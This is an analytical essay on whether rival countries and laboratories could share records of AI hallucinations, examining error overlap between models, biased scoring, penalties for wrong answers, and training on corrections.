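The United States and China may have little room to add to their agenda. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. He is one of several experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which says the two countries could set up a way to notify each other of incidents but are unlikely to cooperate on technology. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that even for notification, both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably some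 dedicated technical staff. A shared hallucination dataset would need people with similar skills.

The best reply is that building a shared dataset doesn't require a president's time. Universities and companies could agree on a format for error records while diplomats discuss nuclear weapons, and they could start with a few hundred records.

Supporters can also point out that testing is already on the official agenda. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A common record format could be part of that exchange, although nothing he said suggests he had hallucinations in mind.

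Another possible reply is that easy cooperation builds trust for harder cooperation. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made this argument about the Shenzhen summit, but his example of easy cooperation was farm trade, which he contrasted with AI. Supporters would have to show that sharing error records is closer in difficulty to farm trade than to trade in chips.

### A model that errs less is a better model

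In *Topics for track IIs* (2024), Guest and Williams of IAPS ask what American and Chinese experts could discuss in unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues, without doing harm. They consider the risk that the experts might spread knowledge of how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities, or reveal how capable or fragile their own country's systems are.

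Guest and Williams therefore favor safety research with low "capabilities externalities", meaning research that does little to make AI systems more useful. Examples include work on keeping AI systems safe when they interact with one another and on stopping them from seeking excessive influence. Guest and Williams are warier of methods like reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the outputs that human judges prefer. This makes the model easier to steer, and therefore more useful to whoever steers it.

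They do not discuss hallucinations, but reliability work fits their criterion poorly. A model that stops inventing software functions will write better code, including code for cyberattacks. A model that summarises documents accurately is as useful to an intelligence agency as to a law firm. It would be difficult to design a fix for hallucinations that improved safety without also making the model more useful.

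This objection is likely to carry weight in Washington. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, quotes Bessent as warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. In May, Bessent said the United States could hold talks with China on AI because the United States was in the lead.

Supporters can reply that a record of a hallucination is much less revealing than a method. Guest and Williams worry mostly about technical details that are not yet public, whereas a record of a chatbot naming the wrong county court gives a rival only a fact about the court that is already public. Bucknall and colleagues likewise saw only limited risk in joint datasets. Guest and Williams also do not say that experts should avoid every topic that fails their test. They concede that many technical safety insights will contribute at least somewhat to a rival's capabilities,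 and they leave open how to weigh that against the benefits.

A pool used mainly to train error detectors might look better by Guest and Williams's criterion. They favor sharing work on anomaly detection, which they regard as more a safeguard than an improvement in performance, and a program that flags doubtful statements is somewhat similar. But a good error detector also makes a model more useful, so the objection would still apply, though less strongly.

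The capability objection is also hard to reconcile with the doubts about missing facts. If 10,000 corrected facts would barely improve an American model, they would barely improve a Chinese one, and if they would make a Chinese model much stronger, they would also be valuable to American developers. An opponent of pooling can still reasonably argue that the benefit and the risk are both small and that pooling isn't worth the effort, but that position is less alarming than either objection alone.

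### Pooling among allies only

Allies such as the United States, Britain and Japan could get around the capability objection by pooling errors only among themselves. Rivals would receive nothing, and hallucinations would not take up time in meetings with Beijing. The allies could also collect errors made by open Chinese models without China's help.

Countries that built a pool without China would lose some expertise, since few contributors would know the courts of Gansu. They would also give up the strongest reason for helping a rival, which is that a hallucination in a Chinese military system could endanger everyone. They would have to keep the records private, because rivals could read a published list too, and fewer outsiders would then be able to catch a wrong reference answer.

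An allies-only pool also has a political drawback. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University opposes letting a handful of technologically advanced countries govern AI as a "closed club" and wants the Global South to take part. She was writing about cooperation between China and the United States in general, but an allies-only pool is fairly close to what she opposes. A hospital in Kenya that relies on a Chinese or American model would have no say in which errors the members recorded, and perhaps no access to the list.

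### Four questions of fact

No experiment can settle how much a small gain in reliability is worth beside a small reduction in the risk of war. But much of the disagreement depends on facts that people could find out:

- Does an error found in one model help anyone to find or fix errors in another? The value of a pool to partners depends on this, and so does its value to rivals.
- Can a set of known errors compare models fairly? If it cannot, anyone who wants to rank models will need fresh tests, whatever else the pool is good for.
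- Can contributors in different countries agree on what an error is? Norman and colleagues' evaluator rated a physician a worse hallucinator than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that was within one country and one language.
- Would companies and governments share their records, and on what terms? A pool that costs diplomats no time still needs contributors who are willing to describe their own models' failures and free to do so.

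## Whether an error found in one model helps to find or fix errors in another

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou sends a laboratory in San Francisco 100 questions that the Hangzhou model got wrong. If the San Francisco model answers 90 of them correctly, its engineers learn of ten failures and waste some time on the other questions. If it answers only 20 correctly, they learn of 80 failures without a long search.

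Error overlap is the extent to which two models fail on the same items. To measure it, one compares

P(B fails | A failed) with P(B fails)

where P(B fails | A failed) is the chance that model B fails on an item that model A failed on, and P(B fails) is B's failure rate on all items of the same kind. If the two are equal, a list of A's failures is no better for testing B than questions picked at random.

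*The Detectability Gap* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, compared two models, LLaDA and Dream, on the same 600 prompts. LLaDA hallucinated on 381 of them, Dream on 372, and both on 347. Dream therefore hallucinated on 91% of the prompts on which LLaDA did, but on only 11% of the rest.

Dream failed on about 91% of the prompts that LLaDA failed on, but it also failed on 62% of all the prompts. An engineer testing Dream would therefore have found only about one and a half times as many failures with a list of LLaDA's errors as with the same number of fresh prompts.

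### How often models fail together

A list of one model's errors is much more useful for finding another's when both models are usually right. The test *FinGREAT* (October 2026) includes a task in which 44 models classify 483 financial passages. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each failed on 35 passages, or about 7%, and 27 of these were the same. When one failed, the other also failed 77% of the time. At these rates, a tester would need over 1,000 fresh passages to find 77 failures in GPT-6 Astra, but only 100 passages that Claude Fable 5.1 had already got wrong.

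Misclassifying a passage is a borderline case of hallucination. The researchers also could not tell whether the shared errors came from the models or from ambiguous passages. If the reference answer is wrong, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, which makes the models look more alike than they are.

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) looked at hallucinations more directly by putting 827 Arabic questions to 17 American, Chinese and Arabic models and having people label the answers. For each pair of models, it reports a Jaccard score, which is the number of questions both models failed divided by the number at least one failed. Pairs from the same family scored between 62% and 70% for Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Qwen.

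Jaccard scores are hard to interpret because they depend on how often each model fails. Two models with unrelated errors that each failed on half the questions would score 33% by chance. GPT-5, the most accurate of the 17 models, made so few errors that its scores with other models could hardly have been much higher. Those scores were often below 35%, and Alansari and Luqman suggest that GPT-5's errors are more distinct. If DeepSeek V3 had failed on every question that GPT-5 failed on, the pair would have scored only 46%. A score of 35% would mean that DeepSeek V3 failed on 82% of the questions that GPT-5 failed on, compared with 55% of all the questions.

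The table converts some of the published figures into the two chances defined above.

| Errors recorded in | Tried on | Source | Failure rate on all items | Failure rate on the other model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Dream | *The Detectability Gap* | 62% | 91% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | *FinGREAT* | 7% | 77% |
| Claude Opus | Claude Sonnet | Alansari and Luqman | 36% | 79% |
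| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | Alansari and Luqman | 58% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | Grok 4 with reasoning | Alansari and Luqman | 53% | 72% |

The Arabic figures probably overstate the overlap. Alansari and Luqman began with 1,153 usable questions and dropped every one that two or fewer of the 17 models got wrong, which left 327. They then wrote 500 more without testing them on the models first. A real catalogue would not filter out the less common errors, and would include many that only one model makes.

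Translation seems to produce many errors that only one model makes. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations of texts from Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist scripture, and found 150 passages with at least one major error. In 132 of these, only one model had made a major error, and in none had all four. However, the study assessed only the translations that differed most from existing ones, 278 of a possible 600, so it may have missed some shared errors. Models may also share fewer errors in translation simply because there are more ways to mistranslate a verse than to misclassify a passage.

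Overlap also varies with the difficulty of the items. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that handle text, images and sound, first on clean inputs and then on deliberately corrupted ones. The average Jaccard score rose from 0.17 to as much as 0.49, and the number of examples that at least ten models failed from 17 to 122. Some of that rise is arithmetic, since models that fail more often will fail on the same items more often, but it still means that no single figure can describe the overlap between two models.

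### When models give the same wrong answer

Two models can give different wrong answers to the same question. That may not matter to an engineer looking for test questions, but someone who wants to warn the public about a particular falsehood needs to know whether several models repeat it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

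Random choice is a fairly weak baseline, because both people and models choose some wrong options more often than others. Still, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and that more accurate models did too, even after allowing for shared companies and designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

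The models in that study are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

For 98.4% of the questions, however, at least one of the 15 models was right. Questions that every model gets wrong are rare in other studies too. All 44 models failed on only two of the 483 passages in *FinGREAT*, and all 37 models in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) failed on only 160 of more than 12,000 questions. So for almost any recorded error, some model already gives the right answer, but counting votes will not show which one. This is a good argument for including expert-checked reference answers in the records.

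Models also give matching answers to questions about invented concepts more often than chance would predict. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models invent concepts in subjects such as physics and law, write multiple-choice questions about them, and mark one answer as "correct". On the questions they attempted, other models chose the marked answer 54% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing.

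The researchers also had a model write a textbook paragraph about its made-up concept before writing the question. The models that answered never saw the paragraph, but 86% of the time they picked the answer the question's writer intended. The intended answer was often the longest option, which helped somewhat, but Zhou and colleagues could not fully explain the result with such clues. When they tried 340 of the questions themselves, they did much worse than the models.

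This suggests that models from different companies have learned similar ideas of what sounds plausible. All 13 models came from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama families, so the experiment does not cover Chinese models. It is also easier for models to choose the same one of four options than to invent the same falsehood independently.

### Invented software packages

Software packages provide a stricter test, because a model has to come up with the name itself. Programmers install these pieces of ready-made code by name from public registries, where criminals can register the names that models invent.

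In an experiment on 16 models from 2023 and 2024, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the independent researcher Aleksandr Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models. Together they invented 2,282 different names, including 104 that all five invented. A typical pair of models shared 22% of the names that either had invented.

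Those 104 names are under 5% of the invented names, but by Churilov's counts they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 times that the five models mentioned an invented package, or 42%. A programmer who blocked them would therefore avoid about two-fifths of the invented recommendations in this experiment, whichever of the five models had made them.

How often a model repeats its own error is a useful baseline for judging whether another model will make the same error. The researchers in the earlier experiment took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each another ten times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. A developer who receives a record of a name that never came back should not expect another model to produce it, since the original model did not repeat it.

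Programmers can catch an invented package name by looking it up in the registry, but only until a criminal registers that name. After that, a dated record that models were inventing the name before anyone registered it would be a useful warning. Churilov found at least 23 names that models still recommended although packages with those names had once contained malware.

Publishing such a list might help criminals choose names. Churilov's list was accidentally public for about six months, so he could check whether this had happened. People registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison could have detected only a large increase, and he knew of just 20 downloads from the open archive that held the list.

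His corrections also show how bad records can create false overlap. An earlier version of his list of names invented by all five models contained 121 Python package names, but 26 of them were not errors. Programmers sometimes install a package under one name and refer to it in code by another, as with scikit-learn and sklearn, and the models had used the second name correctly. A similar mistake can distort the results of a whole study. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the hallucination rate in one set of tests was 24.7%, but it would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted modules that come with the programming language as hallucinations.

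### American and Chinese models

Among the ten pairs of models Churilov compared, the highest overlap was between a Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.2, and an American one, GPT-5.4-mini. Both invented 344 of the 1,005 names that at least one of them invented, or 34%. The overlap between Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only about 18%. He could not tell whether DeepSeek and OpenAI had used similar training data or their models had learned the same naming patterns. In *FinGREAT*, too, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma4-12B both failed on 58 of the 100 passages that at least one of them failed on.

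These examples are encouraging for pooling between the two countries, but they concern programming and finance, where developers everywhere probably train on much the same material. There is likely to be less overlap on local subjects.

The evidence on Chinese subjects partly supports this. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) tested knowledge of Chinese culture. The Chinese models answered every multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank question correctly, while the American models scored 6.5 and 10.7 percentage points lower. The Chinese models made none of the American models' errors on those questions, so records of those errors would not have helped a Chinese laboratory.

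The American laboratory would not have gained from the Chinese models' errors either, because there were none. It would have needed Chinese experts to check its own model's answers. For local subjects, a partner's most useful contribution may be expertise, which a pool limited to each model's own errors would not include.

Models from both countries may fail at the same task in different ways. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) tests whether models can match Chinese internet slang to an English equivalent. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were wrong, they most often chose an expression with a similar use but a different meaning or tone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max chose literal translations more often. On the Chinese logic puzzles in *HyperLogic* (2026), by contrast, models from both countries mainly miscounted the possibilities that the rules allow. Such miscounts made up between 50%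 and 64% of each model's errors.

These two studies compare types of error, so they cannot show whether the models failed on the same questions. They do suggest that a developer might learn from a record of a foreign model's error even when its own model answers that question correctly. For example, a record of a Chinese model missing a possibility in a puzzle is a reason to write more puzzles of that kind.

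### How quickly a list goes out of date

Developers replace models quickly, so a record has to help with models built after it was written. The cleanest test would be to give successor models the questions that an old model failed and count how many they still fail. The scores in *HalluScore* allow a rough version of this test for OpenAI's models.

GPT-4o, from May 2024, gave factually wrong answers to 341 of the 827 questions (41.2%). GPT-5, from August 2025, did so on 208 (25.2%). Even if GPT-4o had also failed all 208 of those questions, at least 133 of its 341 errors (39%) no longer applied to GPT-5 about 15 months later. The true share is probably higher, since GPT-5 presumably made some new errors.

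But newer models do not always make fewer errors. OpenAI's o3, which came out between the two, failed on 80% of the questions. A developer who had stopped checking the old questions because GPT-4o did fairly well on them would have missed this, so there is good reason to rerun old records after every update.

A catalogue of misleading questions will probably stay useful for longer than a catalogue of missed facts, if the pattern Alansari and Luqman found holds. They used many new questions and some translated from TruthfulQA, an older English benchmark. Even the strongest models still failed on questions with a false assumption, such as "When did Saudi Arabia gain independence from colonial rule?", to which the right answer is that it was never a colony. Models did better on plain questions of fact.

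The prompts about software packages were about as hard for the best model of 2026 as for the best model of 2024. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training, but this would normally lower their error rates. The individual package names that models invent may well have changed, but outsiders cannot easily compare the two sets because the 2024 researchers kept their list private to prevent misuse. Keeping a pooled catalogue private would also make it harder to find out how quickly it goes out of date.

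### Training on corrections

Fixing an error in another model is harder than using a record to find it. It also matters whether a developer corrects one recorded answer or reduces the tendency that produced it.

The most direct fix is to train the model on the correct answers. Researchers tested this under controlled conditions in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned models (trained them further after their main training) to answer questions without looking anything up, and varied the share of examples that contained facts the model did not already know. The models learned those examples much more slowly than the others, and as they eventually learned them, their tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion.

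Repairing models with a catalogue of known hallucinations has a serious problem. The correct answers in the catalogue are, almost by definition, answers the model did not give, so a developer who trains on all of them may fix the listed errors but cause others.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible reason. After a model learns a new fact, the words in the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned that an obscure poet came from Leeds may be more likely to say that other poets did too.

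A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the fact. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) counted hallucinations in which the model had given the right answer a probability of at least 20%. For example, a model might begin to write "Moscow" when the answer is Saint Petersburg. Such cases made up 16% of hallucinations in the smallest model, which had 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and 47% in a model with 70 billion.

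Corrections may be safer in these cases because they reinforce something the model has partly learned. *Gradual Learning* (2024) summarises earlier work in which training a model on facts it was already likely to get right improved its accuracy on new questions and preserved its earlier learning. If larger models continue the trend, a growing share of their errors may be repairable in this way.

Repeat runs could help to sort these errors. If the right answer turns up in three runs out of ten, the model probably has some knowledge of the fact, and training on the correction seems reasonable. If it never turns up, the developer might do better to give the model a search tool or teach it to abstain. Nobody seems to have tested a catalogue sorted in this way, and sorting one would take many more runs than contributors are likely to record by default.

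Teaching a model to abstain on a listed item might also change how it answers other questions. The 2025 paper cites research in which models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers they had seen for unfamiliar questions in training. A model trained to admit ignorance may therefore learn to do so more widely, whereas one trained on confident dates will presumably learn to give confident dates. Yona and colleagues' objection still applies, since an "I don't know" label becomes wrong once the model has learned the fact.

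A developer could instead use the records for preference training, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers to the same question. An error record already contains such a pair. If the better answer is one person's birthday, however, training on the pair does little to help the model with other people's birthdays. Pairs that favor an abstention over a false date more directly address the model's tendency to guess.

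Engineers can also edit a model's parameters to replace a single fact. This is difficult because other facts can depend on the one replaced. If engineers correct Kalai's birthday, the model should also change its answer about his star sign, but it should leave everyone else's birthday alone. The prompt in the original record checks neither. The wording of a question can also matter. Alansari and Luqman found models that correctly denied that cracking one's fingers causes disease, but linked it to arthritis when the question mentioned arthritis. A developer who tests a repair should therefore use several paraphrases and some related questions, along with the prompt in the record.

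In the 2024 package experiment, further training reduced two models' tendency to invent packages but also lowered their scores on a standard programming test. The researchers collected the models' answers, removed those with invented packages, and trained the two models on the 560,000 that remained. The share of packages that were invented fell from 16.1% to 2.7% for a DeepSeek model, but its programming score also fell by about half, from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama's share of invented packages fell by a smaller proportion, from 26.3% to 10.3%, and its programming score dropped by only about three points.

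The records of errors were used here to filter the training data, and the models learned from good examples. This is a more promising use of a catalogue than repeatedly training a model on its mistakes, but a developer would also need hundreds of thousands of good answers and would have to check what else the training had damaged.

### Do error detectors work on other models?

A developer who cannot stop a model from hallucinating may still be able to flag its doubtful statements with an error detector. Whether labelled errors from other models help to train the detector depends partly on what it uses as input.

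Some detectors read activity inside the model. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) identified a few neurons, or small processing units, whose activity predicted hallucinations in Google's Gemma 3 4B. Detectors trained on one set of questions worked to some extent on two others, which is encouraging for reusing records within one model. Gemma and MedGemma, Google's medical version of it, shared only three of the neurons, although that is far more than chance would produce.

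A detector that relies on Gemma's neurons would not work directly on DeepSeek's models, which have different neurons. A laboratory could instead put the pooled questions to its own model, label the answers and train its own detector. The shared dataset would save it the work of writing questions and finding reference answers.

Other detectors compare a model's answers over repeated runs. *The Detectability Gap* sorts hallucinations into two types by how these answers compare, and one type is easier to detect than the other. LLaDA and Dream produced different types on 57% of the prompts where both hallucinated, so a method that caught LLaDA's error could miss Dream's on the same prompt.

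Detectors that judge only the finished text can at least run on any model's output. In the 2024 package experiment, researchers asked models whether package names were real. GPT-4 Turbo caught 91% of the names that other models had invented and 89% of its own. GPT-3.5 caught 78% of other models' invented names and 82% of its own. For this kind of error, then, it made little difference which model had made the mistake. However, the researchers had not trained the models on labelled errors, and package names are unusually easy to check.

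A better test would be to train a detector on the errors of several models and try it on a model left out of its training data. Researchers could use Alansari and Luqman's human labels for the answers of 17 models, training on 16 models and testing on the seventeenth, then repeating this with a different model left out each time. To measure what foreign records add, they could train one detector on answers from American models alone and another on answers from American and Chinese models together, using the same number of examples for each.

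## Whether a pool of known errors can compare models fairly

An engineer can learn from a list of another model's failures even if the list was not compiled fairly, but ranking models requires a fair list. Buyers and regulators would want to use a shared pool to find out which model errs least, but the number of errors recorded for each model depends on how hard its laboratory looked for them and how many it chose to share.

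Suppose two laboratories put the same 10,000 questions to their own models, A and B. Each model fails on 10% of them, and the failures are independent, so both fail on about 100 questions. A's laboratory contributes all 1,000 of its model's errors to a shared pool. B's laboratory contributes only 200, including 20 questions that A also failed. The pool then holds 1,000 + 200 − 20 = 1,180 questions.

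If curators run both models on the whole pool, A fails on 1,000 questions, or 85%. B fails on the 200 from its own laboratory and 80 from A's list, for a total of 280, or 24%. The two models are equally reliable, but A looks more than three times as unreliable as B because A's laboratory disclosed more of its model's errors.

Comparing models on a pool of known errors introduces selection bias, the distortion that arises when items are not a random sample of the cases of interest. Scoring models this way would also discourage contributions, because any laboratory that saw the scores would contribute as little as it could.

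### Scoring each model on other laboratories' records

An easy remedy is to score each model only on records that other contributors supplied. A fails on 20 of B's 200 questions and B fails on 100 of A's 1,000, so both correctly get an error rate of 10%. A's result is still less precise because B supplied only 200 questions, and A could by chance have scored anywhere from about 6% to 14%.

The remedy is sturdier than it looks when there are only two models. If each laboratory hands over a random sample of its failures on the same questions, then

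P(A fails | B failed) / P(B fails | A failed) = P(A fails) / P(B fails)

so the ratio of the two scores is right however many errors the models share. The scores themselves can be far too high. By this method Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would each score 77% on *FinGREAT*, far above their true failure rate of 7%, but the tie between them is real.

With three models, unequal overlap between their errors can distort the ranking. Suppose A, B and C each fail on 1,000 of the 10,000 questions, and each laboratory contributes every question its model failed. A and B share 600 errors, perhaps because their developers used similar training data, while C's errors are independent of theirs. A and B each fail on 640 of the 1,900 questions contributed by the other two laboratories, or 34%. C fails on 140 of the 1,400 contributed by the other two, or 10%.

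C looks much more reliable only because it is unusual. If American models share more errors with one another than with Chinese ones, the Chinese model might get a flattering score in a pool with five American contributors and one Chinese one. Curators could avoid this problem by comparing models two at a time, testing each only on the other's records.

That doesn't help if the laboratories collect errors on different subjects. Suppose models A and B both fail on 30% of questions about case law and 5% of questions about geography. If A's laboratory contributes errors about case law and B's contributes errors about geography, B will fail on 30% of A's records, while A will fail on 5% of B's. Curators would have to compare the models within each subject, which they can do only if both laboratories contribute errors on that subject.

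Laboratories may also have different standards for which errors to submit. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 questions are hard, and that both models fail on these in 80% of runs and on the rest in 6%, for an overall failure rate of about 10%. A's laboratory submits only errors that recur in all three reruns. Nearly all of its records are therefore hard questions, and B fails on about 80% of them. B's laboratory submits everything that went wrong once, and A fails on only about 37% of its records. Errors that don't recur could make up a good part of a real pool, since 39% of the invented names in the 2024 package experiment never came back in ten reruns. All contributors would need the same rule about reruns.

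Laboratories would also have to avoid choosing errors that lower a rival's score. B's laboratory could test A on B's 1,000 known errors, assuming A is on public sale, and submit the 100 that A also fails along with 100 others. A would then score 50% and B would still score 10%. Requiring everyone to submit a random sample of failures would prevent this, but outsiders could not easily check that a laboratory had done so.

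### Adding questions that nobody chose for their difficulty

Curators could instead mix in randomly drawn questions, but this works only if they weight the results properly. If they add 1,180 random questions to the 1,180 in the pool and count every failure equally, A fails on 47% of the mixture and B on 17%, so the bias is smaller but still large.

A better method treats the pool as one part of the original 10,000 questions and samples the rest. Of the 8,820 questions outside the pool, curators might draw 882. A fails on none of these, because its laboratory has already handed over every failure, and B fails on about 72, or 8.2%. The pool makes up 11.8% of all the questions, so the estimated failure rates are

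A: 0.118 × 85% + 0.882 × 0% = 10%

B: 0.118 × 24% + 0.882 × 8.2% = 10%

This would be a good solution if every laboratory started from a known list of questions. But many real records would come from users, and nobody knows how many similar questions users asked without getting a false answer. The curators would then have to report the two parts separately and rank models using only the random questions.

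Known failures are still useful for measuring rare errors. If a model gets one drug dose in 2,000 wrong, a random sample of 1,000 dose questions will probably contain no failures.

### A popular test built from failures

SimpleQA, a well-known hallucination test, already uses questions selected in roughly this way. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, which has 4,326 short factual questions. The question writers saw four answers from OpenAI's models to each question and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong.

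This might have made the test unfairly hard for OpenAI's models, so the researchers checked by testing Anthropic's models too. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined to answer another 35.0%. The questions were evidently hard for Claude too, but the comparison may still be unfair because GPT-4o's score might have risen more than Claude's on unscreened questions.

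A year later, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. The researchers found 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and suspect that such clusters often came from a single writer. A pool could easily become lopsided in the same way if one contributor submitted many records on a favourite subject, so curators should probably limit how many records they count on any one topic.

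When thinning out such clusters, Haas and colleagues favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. At the end, they dropped 73 questions that the leading models all got right. That step alone lowered the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.4 to 55.6.

GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.4 points lower. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. Selection bias could explain the falls, since GPT-4o and a predecessor of the two Claude models were used to help choose the questions. But a predecessor of Gemini 2.5 Flash was also used, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by only 1.4 points, which could be chance. Haas and colleagues do not attribute the falls to selection, and they had changed much else about the set, so the results are at most suggestive of selection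 bias.

### What a wrong answer should cost

A fair comparison also needs a rule for abstentions, so that a model can't win by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues propose attaching a confidence threshold, t, to each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

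p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 9 points at 0.9. At a threshold of 0, wrong answers cost nothing and guessing always pays.

The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. Out of every 100 questions in SimpleQA Verified, DeepSeek R1 answered 32.7 correctly and 63.7 wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 3.6. Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2 correctly and 16.3 wrongly, and abstained on 64.5. Under the proposed rule they would have earned these points per 100 questions:

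| Confidence threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32.7 | 19.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −31.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −158.4 | −29.7 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −540.6 | −127.5 |

DeepSeek R1 scores higher than the other model only at thresholds below about 22%. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

Neither ranking is wrong. A quiz writer who looks up every answer anyway might reasonably prefer DeepSeek R1, which gets more questions right, while a clinic should prefer Claude Opus 4. The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek R1 because its instructions didn't include a warning that wrong answers would be penalized. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold included in the instructions for this reason, and DeepSeek R1 might have abstained more often with it.

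Haas and colleagues rank the models by an F-score, as Wei and colleagues did. This is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions that a model gets right and the share of attempted questions that it gets right. DeepSeek R1 comes out ahead, by 33.3 to 28.3. The F-score gives little credit for abstaining. Another guess raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score, so a model at 33.3 gains by guessing even when it is only 17% sure. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the score can reward guessing, and thank Kalai for pointing this out.

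*AA-Omniscience*, the test from Artificial Analysis (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), is stricter. Its index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Models are told to answer only if they are confident, but not what the threshold is. The test's 6,000 questions were filtered for difficulty with models from many laboratories, which presumably spreads any handicap more evenly than in SimpleQA, which relied on OpenAI's models.

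At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the most accurate, each answering 39% of questions correctly. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, which works out to an index of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of questions correctly and came first with an index of 4.8.

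Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with an index of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. Gemini 4 Argon has since reached a hallucination rate of 4%, so models seem to be quickly getting better on this test, both at answering correctly and at knowing when to abstain.

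The members of an international pool could publish each model's numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and let a hospital or a newspaper apply its own penalty for wrong answers. They would not have to agree on one threshold. They would still need to include random questions, because a model loses little by abstaining when every question is notoriously difficult.

### When OpenAI tested Claude

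The rival laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic have already compared hallucinations without pooling any records. In the summer of 2025, each ran in-house safety tests on the other's public models. Only OpenAI seems to have tested for hallucination. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half as covering flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse and the undermining of oversight.

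OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests. Their accuracy was still low when they did answer. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini refused less often and hallucinated more, in a difficult setting without tools such as web browsing.

OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models were aware of their uncertainty, but thought that so many refusals limited the models' usefulness and recommended specific work on the problem. A hospital with a threshold of 0.9 might have recommended the same for o3's wrong answers. OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison, partly because it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's.

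The difference in refusals was probably not specific to OpenAI's questions. When the Google researchers tested models on SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on about 65% of questions, o4-mini on 3.5% and o3 on 0.7%.

Neither company had to hand over a list of its model's errors, and OpenAI could access the Claude models through the same interface as any customer. This is much easier than pooling errors, and two countries could do the same with any models they can both use. Its weakness is that a company chooses the questions on which it grades a competitor, and Anthropic might have chosen different ones.

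### When a model has seen the answers

Contamination can also distort a comparison. Suppose a model would normally get 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, but has memorised the answers to 300, including 150 it would otherwise have got wrong. It now gets 350 wrong and looks much more reliable, though it will do no better on other questions. A developer that carefully removes test questions from its training data will therefore look worse than a careless one.

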